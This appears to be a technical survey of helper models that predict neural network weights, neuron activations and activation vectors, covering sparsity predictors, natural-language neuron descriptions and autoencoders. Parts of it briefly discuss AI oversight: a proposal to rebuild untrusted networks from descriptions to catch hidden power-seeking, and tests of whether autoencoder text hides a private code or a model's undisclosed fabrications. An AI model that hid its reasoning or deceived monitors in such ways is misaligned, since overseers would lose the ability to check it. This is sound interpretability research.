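A helper model that has learned a matrix has to store the matrix's bits in its own parameters. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how many bits a model can store. They trained small language models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, and because the sequences have no pattern, a model can predict them only by memorising them. The amount memorised is the information in the dataset minus the number of bits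 needed to encode the dataset using the model.

The amount a model memorised rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off, at about 25 million bits for a model with 6.86 million parameters. Across model sizes, this limit grew by 3.64 bits for each added parameter. Individual models averaged 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and only 3.83 at 32-bit, so most of the extra bits were not used to store data. Morris and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on capacity, because training may miss more efficient ways to store the data.

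A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, which take up 67 million bits at 4 bits each. A helper model that memorises 3.6 bits per parameter would need about 18.6 million parameters to hold them, more than the matrix has weights. Stored at 16 bits per parameter, the helper takes up 37 MB, compared with 33.6 MB for the exact matrix and 8.4 MB for a good 4-bit code. The helper's error on a random matrix is at least 0.68% if it has as many parameters as the matrix has weights, and at least 29% if it has a quarter as many.

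The figure of 3.6 is far from universal:

- *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which language models stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a method like that of Morris and colleagues, but with random labels, and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. The experiment didn't pick out the point in training when storage peaked, which may have lowered the result.
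- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two best-known estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

At 2 bits per parameter, the helper for the example matrix would need 34 million parameters, and at 0.78 bits more than 85 million.

A helper can also store far more than 3.6 bits per parameter. If it is a single linear layer the same size as W, training it on enough of W's inputs and outputs makes its parameters equal to W's, so each one holds all 16 bits. But this helper is just a copy of the component. The lower figures are more relevant to a network that has to store W in parameters arranged differently.

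### Networks that output weights

Researchers had trained networks to reproduce weights before these measurements. In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) tried to make a network output its own weights. The name comes from the quine, a computer program that prints its own source code. A layer with A inputs and B outputs has A × B weights, far more than it can output at once, so Chang and Lipson numbered the weights. The network receives a number and outputs the corresponding weight.

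Chang and Lipson's network had 20,100 weights. Its predictions of them had a typical error of 0.067 before training and 0.040 after ordinary training. Replacing the weights with the network's own predictions between rounds of training lowered the error to 0.0065. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because replacement also shrinks the weights, and a network whose weights are all zero predicts them perfectly. They found that replacement without training soon led to all-zero weights, while combining it with training kept the weights at a normal size.

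A quine that was also trained to recognise handwritten digits reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for an identical network trained only on the digits. As training continued, the quine got better at recognising digits and worse at reproducing itself. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) argues that such networks hardly count as self-replicating, because they depend on an outside scheme for matching outputs to weights.

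Chang and Lipson suggested that a network might also learn to replicate other networks, and *NeRN* (Ashkenazi, Rimon and colleagues, 2022) presented one that did. This predictor takes the position of a small block of weights in a trained image classifier and outputs the block, usually nine weights. It learned to match the original weights, the classifier's final outputs, and the activations in between. Without the original weights as a target, a rebuilt 20-layer classifier scored about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. With the weights as the only target it scored 88.4%, and with all three targets 91.0%, close to the original's 91.7%.

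Neighbouring weights in a trained network have little in common, which makes them hard to learn as a function of position. Reordering the blocks so that similar ones were next to each other helped, at the cost of storing the order. The results for two larger classifiers were:

| Classifier | Size of weights | Size of predictor | Original accuracy | Rebuilt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56, 10 classes | 3.25 MB | 1.83 MB | 93.52% | 93.15% |
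| ResNet18, 1,000 classes (top five guesses) | 41.91 MB | 22.87 MB | 89.08% | 88.79% |

The predictors reconstruct the weights well but compress them poorly. Both the classifiers and the predictors used 32-bit numbers, so the predictors took up about 18 bits per original weight, several times what current quantisation methods need for language models. NeRN does share one useful property with those methods, at least in the layer that Ashkenazi and colleagues examined: the filters it reproduced most accurately tended to be the ones with the strongest activations.

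### Storing weights and using them

The 2^(−2R) bound doesn't limit computing time, and the methods that come close to it don't reduce the amount of arithmetic. In the setting that Ordentlich and Polyanskiy study, the computer loads the compressed weights, expands them to full precision and then does the ordinary multiplication, which still takes 33.6 million FLOPs per input for the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The method can still run faster, because loading weights from memory is the main bottleneck when a language model generates text, and 4-bit weights need only a quarter of the memory traffic of 16-bit weights.

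NeRN is further from being usable as a component. Its predictor for the 56-layer classifier does roughly a million FLOPs to produce nine weights, while using a weight once takes two FLOPs. To classify an image, you have to rebuild the classifier and run it, much as the person who had memorised KataGo's weights would have to do the calculations by hand.

A helper that goes straight from x to Wx avoids the rebuilding, but an ordinary network uses every parameter in every forward pass, at about two FLOPs each. The helper with 18.6 million parameters would therefore need 37 million FLOPs, slightly more than the exact multiplication. To use only a quarter of the exact multiplication's FLOPs, the helper could have only a quarter as many parameters as there are weights, which brings back the 29% floor. A predictor built from lookup tables avoids this trade-off because it reads only a few of its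 stored entries for each input.

Even these estimates for the helper are optimistic, because Morris and colleagues measured how well models recall sequences they have seen. A model that can output a matrix entry by entry may still be unable to multiply a new input by it in one forward pass.

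## Predicting activation functions and which neurons will fire

An activation function is a known rule, so it doesn't need a learned predictor. ReLU, for example, takes one comparison per neuron, while computing the pre-activation it acts on can take thousands of multiplications. The pre-activation fully determines the output, so all uncertainty about the output comes from predicting the pre-activation imperfectly.

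ReLU passes on an error in the predicted pre-activation unchanged when the true and predicted values are both positive, and removes it when both are negative. In the small network from the first section, the first neuron's pre-activation at (1, 2) is −1. If we predict −0.5, the error has no effect on the output, because ReLU turns both numbers into zero. If we predict 0.5, we wrongly treat the neuron as active and predict an output of −2 instead of −3.

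### Errors near zero

If prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, a pre-activation of 0.05 gets the wrong sign 31% of the time, and one of 0.3 only about 0.1% of the time. The overall chance of a wrong sign follows from a short geometric argument:

1. Suppose the true pre-activation z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the prediction is z + e, where e is an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation τ.
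2. Plot z/σ and e/τ as the two coordinates of a point. Both are standard normal, so the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin.
3. The sign is wrong when e is opposite in sign to z and larger in size. Those points fill two opposite wedges beside the e-axis, each with an angle of arctan(τ/σ).
4. The two wedges together take up a share arctan(τ/σ)/π of the full circle, and this share is the chance of a wrong sign.

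For a relative squared error of 1%, τ/σ is 0.1 and the chance is 3.2%. Half the neurons are active, and the predictor misses 3.2% of those. Nearly all the missed neurons have tiny outputs, so setting them to zero adds a relative squared error of only about 0.02% to the layer's output. Using the predicted values for every neuron would give an error of about 1%, nearly fifty times as much. A rough prediction is therefore much safer for choosing which neurons to compute exactly than for replacing their outputs.

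*Low-Rank Approximations for Conditional Feedforward Computation in Deep Neural Networks* (2013) used this idea early on, estimating signs from a low-rank copy of the weights. As the rank rose, the extra error shrank far faster when the network took only the signs from the copy than when it also took the values.

In trained ReLU networks most pre-activations are negative, so accuracy overstates how well a predictor finds the active neurons. Suppose we shift the distribution in the example until only 5% of neurons are active, and keep the same errors. The predictor now gets 99.2% of signs right, but its recall, the share of active neurons that it flags, is about 93%.

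A false positive, an inactive neuron flagged as active, wastes computation but doesn't change the result, because ReLU still returns the correct zero. A false negative removes an active neuron's contribution and alters the input to every later layer, so designers tend to favour recall. *ProSparse* (2024) trained predictors on about 400,000 examples and kept the version with the highest recall.

*LLM in a flash* (Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2023) kept a language model's weights in flash memory and loaded only the neurons that were predicted to fire. This cut the data read for each token from 6.7 GB to 0.9 GB. Most of the false positives had pre-activations close to zero, which is where most mistakes should occur according to the calculation above.

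### Deja Vu

The best-known system of this kind is Deja Vu. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested it mainly on OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Each layer of OPT-175B has an attention block, which draws on earlier words, and an MLP block with 49,152 neurons.

Liu and colleagues first checked how much of the model a given input needs. They ran the model once and recorded which neurons and attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) produced large outputs, then ran it again using only those. The results were much the same, even though the second run skipped up to 95% of the neurons and 80% of the heads. This procedure saves no computation because the first run uses the whole model, so Deja Vu has to predict which neurons and heads will produce large outputs before running them.

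It does so with a small helper network of two fully connected layers for each MLP block. The helper takes 12,288 numbers as input and returns a score for each neuron. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) gives the usual formula for such predictors, in which two thin matrices produce the scores, as in a low-rank approximation, and a final function maps each score to a value between 0 and 1. Neurons that score above 0.5 count as active. Training fits the matrices to records of whether each neuron was active, rather than to the pre-activations.

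Liu and colleagues ran the full model on 500 random samples of C4, a collection of web text, and recorded which neurons' outputs exceeded a threshold. They used these records as labels to train the predictors, and trained similar predictors for the attention heads.

An MLP block in OPT-175B takes only 0.2 milliseconds to run on eight GPUs, while two standard search methods for finding the neurons that best match an input took more than 4 and more than 10 milliseconds. Even a fast predictor would cause a delay if the block had to wait for it, so Deja Vu runs each predictor during the preceding computation, on an earlier version of the block's input. This works because each block makes only a small change to the numbers passing through the model. From the second layer on, the inputs to consecutive layers had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

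Liu and colleagues reported that the predictors' accuracy on held-out data was above 99% in the early layers and about 93% in the last ones. They did not report recall, and accuracy is hard to interpret without it because most of the neurons are inactive.

When Deja Vu skipped 85% of MLP neurons but no attention heads, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 10.80, compared with 10.82 for the original. When it skipped attention heads too, average accuracy on the test tasks stayed about the same until about 75% of the model was skipped. At that level, Deja Vu generated text 1.8 to 2 times as fast as FasterTransformer, the leading software at the time.

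Most of the speedup comes from loading fewer weights. Liu and colleagues estimated that generating 128 tokens takes about 18 milliseconds of arithmetic and 2.6 seconds of moving weights from memory. The speedup is largest when the computer handles one text at a time, because with several at once it has to load the weights of every neuron needed for any of them.

*PowerInfer* (Song, Mi et al., 2023) adapted the approach to a home computer whose graphics card is too small to hold the whole model. In one MLP block of a smaller OPT model, 26% of the neurons produced 80% of the activations. PowerInfer keeps such "hot" neurons on the graphics card, leaves the rest to the main processor, and uses predictors to skip inactive neurons on both.

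Memory is scarce on such a machine, and Deja Vu's fixed-size predictors for OPT-175B would take up about 27 GB. Song and colleagues used smaller predictors in layers where few neurons fire or where the same ones fire repeatedly, reducing the predictors to 6% of the model's parameters. Shrinking them indiscriminately made the model less accurate. Cutting one predictor from 480 MB to 320 MB lowered its accuracy from 92% to 84%, and the model's score on a commonsense test fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. PowerInfer ran up to 11.7 times as fast as llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, but skipping neurons only about doubled the speed.

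None of these predictors explains what a neuron does. A predictor may correctly forecast that neuron 7,000 will fire on the next word without showing why, and its own weights are no easier to read than the neuron's. Predictors that work from verbal descriptions at least start from an account that people can read.

### Predictors made directly from the weights

A trained predictor has to be rebuilt for each model, and running it can take a lot of computation. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama model converted to use ReLU, PowerInfer's predictor performed 19.4 million operations per MLP block, more than the 17.0 million needed to compute the neurons it didn't skip.

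*SparseInfer* (Shin, Yang and Yi, 2024) predicts which neurons will fire by counting signs. The product of a weight and an input is positive if they have the same sign and negative if they don't. If a neuron has more negative products than positive ones, SparseInfer skips it. This method needs no training and takes 2.2 million simple operations per block. The model ran about 20% faster with it than with PowerInfer.

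Shin and colleagues justify the method by assuming that weights and inputs are independent and normally distributed around zero. Under that assumption, the majority sign would be right only about 72% of the time, because the correlation between the count and the true sum is 2/π. Yet in the best layers, over 99% of the skipped neurons were inactive, presumably because most pre-activations in these models are well below zero. But if 90 of 100 neurons are inactive and the predictor skips 90, a 1% error rate among the skipped neurons still loses about 9% of the active ones.

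Skipping every neuron with more negative products than positive ones lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's score on a school mathematics test from 13.4 to 9.0. Requiring the negative products to outnumber the positive ones by more than 3% in the first 20 layers brought the score back up to 13.0. For a neuron with 4,096 inputs, this stricter rule requires at least 2,079 negative products instead of 2,049.

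*SVDP* (Serbin, Koshkin and colleagues, 2026) returns to low-rank copies of the weights, this time for gated neurons. These multiply the ReLU of one weighted sum, the gate, by a second weighted sum, so the output is zero if the gate's sum is negative. The copy predicts the sign of the gate's sum, and the computer then calculates that sum exactly for the neurons predicted to be positive. Only those whose sum is actually positive go on to the remaining steps. This second check removes false positives before they use much computation, but it can't recover false negatives.

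A low-rank copy of the matrix leaves out its weaker channels, which shifts the copy's outputs, so a threshold of zero misses many active neurons. Serbin and colleagues gave each neuron its own threshold. They started with cautious thresholds and raised one at a time, each time picking the neuron whose missed outputs would affect the layer least. On one 7-billion-parameter model, a plain low-rank copy with zero thresholds reduced the average score on eight tests from 38.9 to 9.7. Fitting the copy to typical inputs raised the score to 31.0, and adding the individual thresholds raised it to 38.8.

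Serbin and colleagues also tested older predictors on the same model:

| Predictor | Science questions (ARC-Easy) | Writing code (HumanEval) | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 75.4 | 17.7 | 38.9 |
| Deja Vu | 75.2 | 2.4 | 33.4 |
| PowerInfer | 74.5 | 15.9 | 37.9 |
| SVDP | 75.3 | 17.7 | 38.8 |

Deja Vu's predictors hardly affected the model's performance on science questions but ruined its ability to write code, probably because mistakes build up over a long answer. The original Deja Vu tests required only short answers, so they could easily have failed to reveal this weakness. But Serbin and colleagues trained the Deja Vu predictors themselves, and on a different model than the original. PowerInfer's predictors, which have the same basic design, did much better, so the training probably matters as much as the architecture.

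### Models whose neurons rarely output zero

According to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), recent language models mainly use gated neurons with smoother activation functions than ReLU, such as SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). SiLU turns −1 into −0.27 and −5 into −0.03, so it shrinks negative pre-activations but doesn't make them zero. A predictor therefore can't rely on the gate's sign alone and has to judge whether the gate's output multiplied by the neuron's other weighted sum is small enough to ignore.

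There are exceptions. *BitSparse* (2026) found that 92.7% of activations were zero in Nemotron-H-8B, which uses the square of ReLU.

Deja Vu's design does poorly on models with smoother activation functions. *Dynamic Activation Pitfalls in LLaMA Models* (2024) tested a predictor of this type on LLaMA-2-7B, counting neurons with small activations as inactive. About 33% of the neurons were active. The predictor marked 71% as active and still missed 14% of the ones that were active.

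*Efficient LLM Inference using Dynamic Input Pruning and Cache-Aware Masking* (2024) separated the effect of the activation function from that of the predictor. It trained identical predictors on Mistral-7B and on a version of it converted to ReLU. With a perfect choice of neurons, the original could lose up to 50% of its activations before its exam score dropped by 1%, while the ReLU version could lose more than 90%. The gap widened when the predictors chose the neurons, because the original model's activations were harder to predict and each mistake was more likely to remove an important one.

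Skipping activations can worsen a model's performance even when some activations are computed exactly before choosing which to skip. *Sirius* (2024) found large losses in mathematical reasoning and coding once methods skipped more than half of the activations. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, traced such losses to shifts in the numbers passed between layers.

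*Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) got better results by predicting both sums. It keeps 4-bit copies of the two weight matrices and multiplies them by only the largest entries of the input. It then ranks neurons by the estimated size of their outputs and computes the top ones exactly with the original weights. In a test of the shortened input alone, about 82% of the chosen neurons were correct.

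After accounting for the computation used for prediction, Prox cut the work in the MLP blocks of Qwen3-8B by 60%, and the model's average score on six tests fell from 76.1 to 73.3. With a 70% cut, the score was 68.6. It fell to 44.3 when Liu, Chen and colleagues skipped the exact computation and passed on the predicted values. The 4-bit copies are evidently accurate enough to rank neurons but not to replace them.

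Another option is to train the model further so that it's easy to choose which neurons to compute. *SGA-Sparse* (Yin and Li, 2026) computes every gate exactly, keeps the 15% to 25% of neurons with the largest gates, and skips the remaining computation for the others. This rule works poorly in an unmodified model, because a neuron with a small gate can have a large second sum. After further training with the rule on about 30 billion tokens, Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters scored within 0.2 to 2.7 points of the originals. But the training changed all the weights, so the gates indicate which neurons matter in the new model and don't predict what the original would have computed.

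## Helper models that predict a neuron from a description of it

A language model can also predict a neuron's activity from a plain-language description of what the neuron responds to, such as "words about deadlines". The model receives only this description and some new text, and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each word. If the predictions are accurate, the description is probably good.

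### How a description gets its score

Researchers at OpenAI introduced the method. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied it to every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and used the much larger GPT-4 as the helper. They did the following for each neuron:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large collection of text and keep the excerpts that activate the neuron most.
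2. Show GPT-4 some of these excerpts, with the activation at each token (a word or part of a word), and have it write a short description.
3. Give another copy of GPT-4 the description and some new text, and have it predict the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This is the description's score.

The prediction in step 3 is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gives each. If GPT-4 gives 60% to 8, 30% to 7 and 10% to 0, the prediction is 6.9.

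Here is an invented example for a neuron described as "words about deadlines".

| | The | report | is | due | on | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Both rows average 3. The squared differences from 3 add up to 68 for the true activations and 78 for the predictions. The products of the matching differences add up to 68, so the score is 68/√(68 × 78), or 0.93.

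The square of a score is the share of the neuron's variation that the predictions account for after the best possible rescaling. This share is 87% in this example, 64% for a score of 0.8, and about 2% for a score of 0.15.

Most of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored low. According to OpenAI's summary under the same title, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151. Scores fell in later layers, and *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) notes that they also dropped sharply for larger target networks.

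One likely reason is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bills and colleagues therefore also searched for weighted combinations of neurons that were easier to describe. In layer 10, the combinations they found had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for individual neurons.

### Putting predictions in place of the real activations

A stricter test is to run the target network with the predicted activations in place of the neuron's own, and see how much its output changes. Bills and colleagues compared this change with the change from fixing the neuron at its average activation:

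score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activation)

A score of 1 means the network behaves exactly as before, and a score of 0 means the description is no more useful than the average. If using the average shifts the network's next-word probabilities by 0.010 and using the predictions shifts them by 0.004, the score is 0.6.

This test takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues used it only to check the correlation score. Atkinson and Feucht report finding correlation a reasonable proxy. The two tests' results can still differ, because correlation ignores the size of the predictions. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which applied both tests to image classifiers, had to fit two numbers per neuron to bring the predictions to the right scale before substituting them. The substitution test is also mild, since the other 307,199 neurons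 keep working normally.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) independently audited the GPT-2 XL descriptions, with much less favourable results. It treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires on all text about some concept and on nothing else. Even the descriptions given the highest confidence had high error rates. The audit also tested whether the neurons carried the described concepts in the network's computation, and found little or no evidence that they did.

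One problem is that the descriptions come from a neuron's strongest activations, which are a small and unusual part of what it does. They also cover only what makes a neuron fire, not the effect of its firing. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, and the same description would score equally well either way.

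### Higher scores since 2023

Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation that studies the internals of AI systems, made the method cheaper and raised its scores. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $0.046 per neuron.

Their main improvement was to write many descriptions of each neuron and keep the best. For one neuron, a description about "technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. They also trained a small model to make the predictions, instead of prompting a large general-purpose model, and then trained another model to write descriptions, using the best ones as training data.

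On 100 random neurons, these descriptions had an average score of 0.61. Descriptions by a human expert, who could see the scores and revise, scored 0.55. When an untrained 70-billion-parameter model made the predictions, the same two sets of descriptions scored 0.38 and 0.34. These descriptions therefore beat the expert's with either predictor, but much of the rise in scores since 2023 comes from training the predictor rather than from better descriptions. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained predictor may learn links between descriptions and activations that a human reader wouldn't see.

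The scores also depend mainly on strong activations, because each test set combined the 20 excerpts that activated the neuron most with five random ones. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues criticise human evaluations for a similar focus, and find that judging descriptions only on the highest-activating inputs gives unreliable results.

More recent methods are meant to make the descriptions less vague. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives a polysemantic neuron several descriptions, one for each kind of text that activates it, and revises them after comparing them with the real activations.

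These helper models don't save computation. Computing one of Llama's neurons from its inputs takes about 16,000 FLOPs. Predicting it with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion FLOPs per token, which is as much as running all of Llama and computing its 458,752 neurons exactly. The only reason to use such a predictor is that people can read the description it works from.

### Describing a whole activation vector

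A neuron's description covers one number on every input. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) instead generated descriptions of an activation vector, the thousands of numbers passing between two layers on a single input. They trained two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser receives the vector and writes a description of under 500 tokens, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close.

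They measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always predicting the average vector and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. After initial training on summaries of the preceding text, the pairs scored 0.3 to 0.4. Full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. In a smaller run on the open model Qwen, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reached 0.70.

Somebody has to run the target network to get the vector that the verbaliser describes, so this isn't prediction in the sense used so far. But it does show that a few paragraphs of text can capture most of the variation in an activation vector.

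To test whether the text had become a private code between the two models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. But many specific claims in the descriptions were false. For example, a description of a text about a Korean dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions.

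Good reconstruction doesn't rule out such errors, because a description that names the wrong king but the right dynasty can still lead to roughly the right vector. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well the reconstructor distinguishes accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones. The reconstructor ranked the real description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it ranked the real description above a copy with one, two or four claims falsified only 56% to 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes more generally that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to recreate the vector.

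More training doesn't reliably help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions could reveal things such as an undisclosed fabrication by the model. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but some later got worse.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the verbaliser's reward instead. Squared error gives the same score to two descriptions that lead to the same best guess, but those descriptions can leave very different ranges of vectors possible. The new reconstructor estimates the whole range, and the verbaliser gets a higher reward when its description makes the true vector more probable. This slowed the growth of false claims in three families of models.

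### Rebuilding a network from its descriptions

If descriptions were good enough, one could throw away the original components and build new ones from the text. A proposal on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, sets out how to do this:

1. Train a network in the usual way, without trusting it.
2. Describe what each component does.
3. Change any description of something the network shouldn't be doing.
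4. For each component, have people carry out the description on some examples, and train a small model to imitate them.
5. Connect the small models in the same arrangement as the original components.
6. Train a single network to reproduce the behaviour of the whole assembly, a step called distillation, so that it costs about as much to run as the original.

In an image classifier, a low-level component might detect edges, and people would mark where the edges are. A higher-level component might receive the locations of windows, wheels and car bodies, and people would mark where a car is likely to be. To reduce the human work, one larger model could learn to imitate how people follow any such description.

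The method is appealing because a mistaken description should show up as poor performance, since the description determines what the component does in the rebuilt network. When researchers only inspect a network, a mistaken description can hide something dangerous. The method works only if the descriptions are complete, people can carry them out, and the small models imitate those people correctly on new examples of the same kind.

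*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) is the most direct test of completeness so far. Paulo and Belrose replaced one MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with a transcoder, a wider block trained to give the same output with far fewer active neurons. The transcoder had 32,768 neurons, each with a one-sentence description, and only 32 were active at a time. Llama 3 8B then predicted every neuron's activation from its description and the text, and Paulo and Belrose fed the predictions into the rest of Pythia.

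The result was about as bad as setting the block's output to zero, mainly because of false positives. The predictor correctly left about 80% of inactive neurons inactive, but it wrongly predicted that the other 20%, more than 6,500 neurons, would be active, when only 32 neurons should be. Even 99% accuracy on inactive neurons would give about ten false positives for every truly active neuron, and 99.9% would give about one.

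Paulo and Belrose had already tried to correct for this by adjusting each neuron's predictions to have the same spread of values as its true activations. This turned most of the false positives into zeros, but it also zeroed many neurons that the predictor had correctly marked as active. Matching the true spread more exactly produced a model that beat zeroing. They expect that calibrating on more predictions would help, but the experiment already needed 327 million predictions. Longer descriptions and a stronger predictor could change the outcome considerably.

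The premise about imitation looks safer, at least for familiar data. When Choi and colleagues tested descriptions on excerpts they had not used to choose them, scores changed by only 0.04 on average. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that natural language autoencoders also lost little accuracy on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model they came from.

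But assembling the small models makes their data less familiar. Each one learns from correct inputs and then has to work with the outputs of other small models, including their mistakes. OpenAI also cautions that even high-scoring descriptions may fail on unusual text, because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it. The final distillation relies on the same premise, although one could still run the full assembly on any input worth checking.

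Whether people can predict a neuron's activations from a description depends on the concept. According to Atkinson and Feucht, people were better at this than GPT-4 in 2023, so ordinary concepts pose no great difficulty. Neurons that represent something people have no word for are harder. According to the proposal, people might then be able to match the network only by copying its low-level arithmetic, without understanding what the arithmetic achieves. A trained predictor like Transluce's doesn't solve this, because it learns to imitate the neuron, while the rebuild needs a model that imitates a person.

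### Small components or large ones

The proposal must also specify how large the described components should be. The first neuron of the small network from the opening section computes how far x₁ exceeds x₂, or zero if it doesn't. This description is short, and anyone can use it to calculate the neuron's output exactly. But a list of millions of such descriptions would be little better than the weights, and nobody could tell from it whether, for example, the network was trying to gain power over its users.

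Large components have the opposite problem. "Chooses strong Go moves" is a fair description of what KataGo's network is for, but nobody could use it to predict the network's next move. If a person followed that description in the network's place, they would play like a person, so a version rebuilt from it would lose most of the original's strength.

One response is to mix components of different sizes and leave some unchanged if they are hard to describe but seem safe. This keeps more of the performance, but the unchanged components will tend to be the ones nobody understands, which a safety check most needs to cover. The performance gain was also small in the one case where researchers have measured it. Paulo and Belrose replaced only some of the transcoder's neurons with predictions, starting with those that had the best descriptions. Whatever share they replaced, switching the same neurons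 off was only slightly worse. When they chose the neurons at random, the predictions did more harm than zeroing the whole block.

The proposal suggests two ways to recover lost performance. Developers could replace some components, retrain the rest of the network, and repeat. Or they could add a small ordinary network beside each described component to supply whatever the description misses, and train it with a penalty that keeps its contribution small. This would at least separate the unexplained part from the rest, so researchers could look for further patterns in it.

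Another response, suggested by a commenter on the proposal, is to fit formulas to components instead of describing them in ordinary language. The commenter pointed to a network trained on modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) that turned out to use Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities. A formula describes that far better than a sentence, and it can replace the component directly, so no helper model has to imitate a person. In the image classifier Inception, researchers understood a family of curve-detecting neurons well enough to write replacement weights by hand.

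*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which audited the GPT-2 XL descriptions, reached a similar view. It suggests that a programming language might be a better choice than English, because English precise enough to describe neurons would take special training to read. A programming language would remove the vagueness, but a precise account of a large component could still be too long for anyone to follow.

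## Models trained to read weights supplied as input

Most of the predictors described so far work for only one target network. A weight reader instead takes the target's weights as part of its input and must handle networks it was not trained on.

Predicting outputs is much harder to learn when the weights are supplied as input. If the matrix W is fixed, n examples are enough to determine every weight. If W changes with each example, the model reading it has to learn how to multiply by any matrix it is given. Each output is then a sum of products of two inputs, a weight and an activation, so doubling all the weights and activations quadruples it. A layer that takes weighted sums of its inputs can't compute these products, and a ReLU network can only approximate them.

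A ReLU network can approximate the product of a weight w and an input x using the identity wx = ((w + x)² − (w − x)²)/4, because it can approximate a square with short straight segments. If w and x both lie between −1 and 1, forty segments of length 0.1 cover every possible sum and difference, and the error in each product stays below 0.001. Larger numbers need more segments. A target network with 2,000 weights requires at least 2,000 such products per input, so a model that multiplies this way does far more arithmetic than the target.

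### One score for a whole network

Early work tried to predict a whole network's accuracy from its weights alone, which is easier than predicting what its parts compute. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small image classifiers for this purpose, 30,000 on each of four datasets, while varying the learning rate, the activation function and other settings. Each classifier had 4,970 weights.

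One study calculated seven statistics of the weights in each layer (the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles) and the same seven for the biases, which are constants that neurons add to their weighted sums. This gave 56 numbers for each four-layer classifier. A set of decision trees using only these numbers predicted the classifiers' accuracy on one dataset with an R² of 0.984, so the squared errors were 1.6% of the variance in accuracy. The same method scored 0.970 when it received all 4,970 weights. Many of the classifiers had failed to learn and were no better than guessing. This probably made the task easier, since failed training is likely to leave recognisable traces in the weights.

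An accuracy score is a far smaller target than a network's outputs. It summarises thousands of outputs in one number, and the size and spread of the weights evidently reveal a lot about how well training went. The outputs depend on which weight connects which neurons, and the statistics discard that information. For example, swapping the two output weights of the small network from the first section gives

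y = −ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Every layer has the same statistics as before, but the output at (2, 1) changes from −1 to 5.

Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, tested a reader based on these statistics on two tasks. In the first, it ranked small classifiers by accuracy with a Kendall's τ of 0.914, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one. In the second, each network stored an image of a handwritten digit by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its brightness. The reader had to name the digit, which depends on what the network outputs, and was right only 39.8% of the time.

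### Learning to multiply from examples

In *Linear algebra with transformers*, Charton (2021) tested whether a network can learn matrix arithmetic when the matrix is part of the input. Transformers, the design behind most language models, received a matrix and a vector as a sequence of symbols and had to write the product in the same form. The best encoding used three symbols per number, so 3.14 became a plus sign, 314 and an exponent of −2. The matrices had random entries between −10 and 10.

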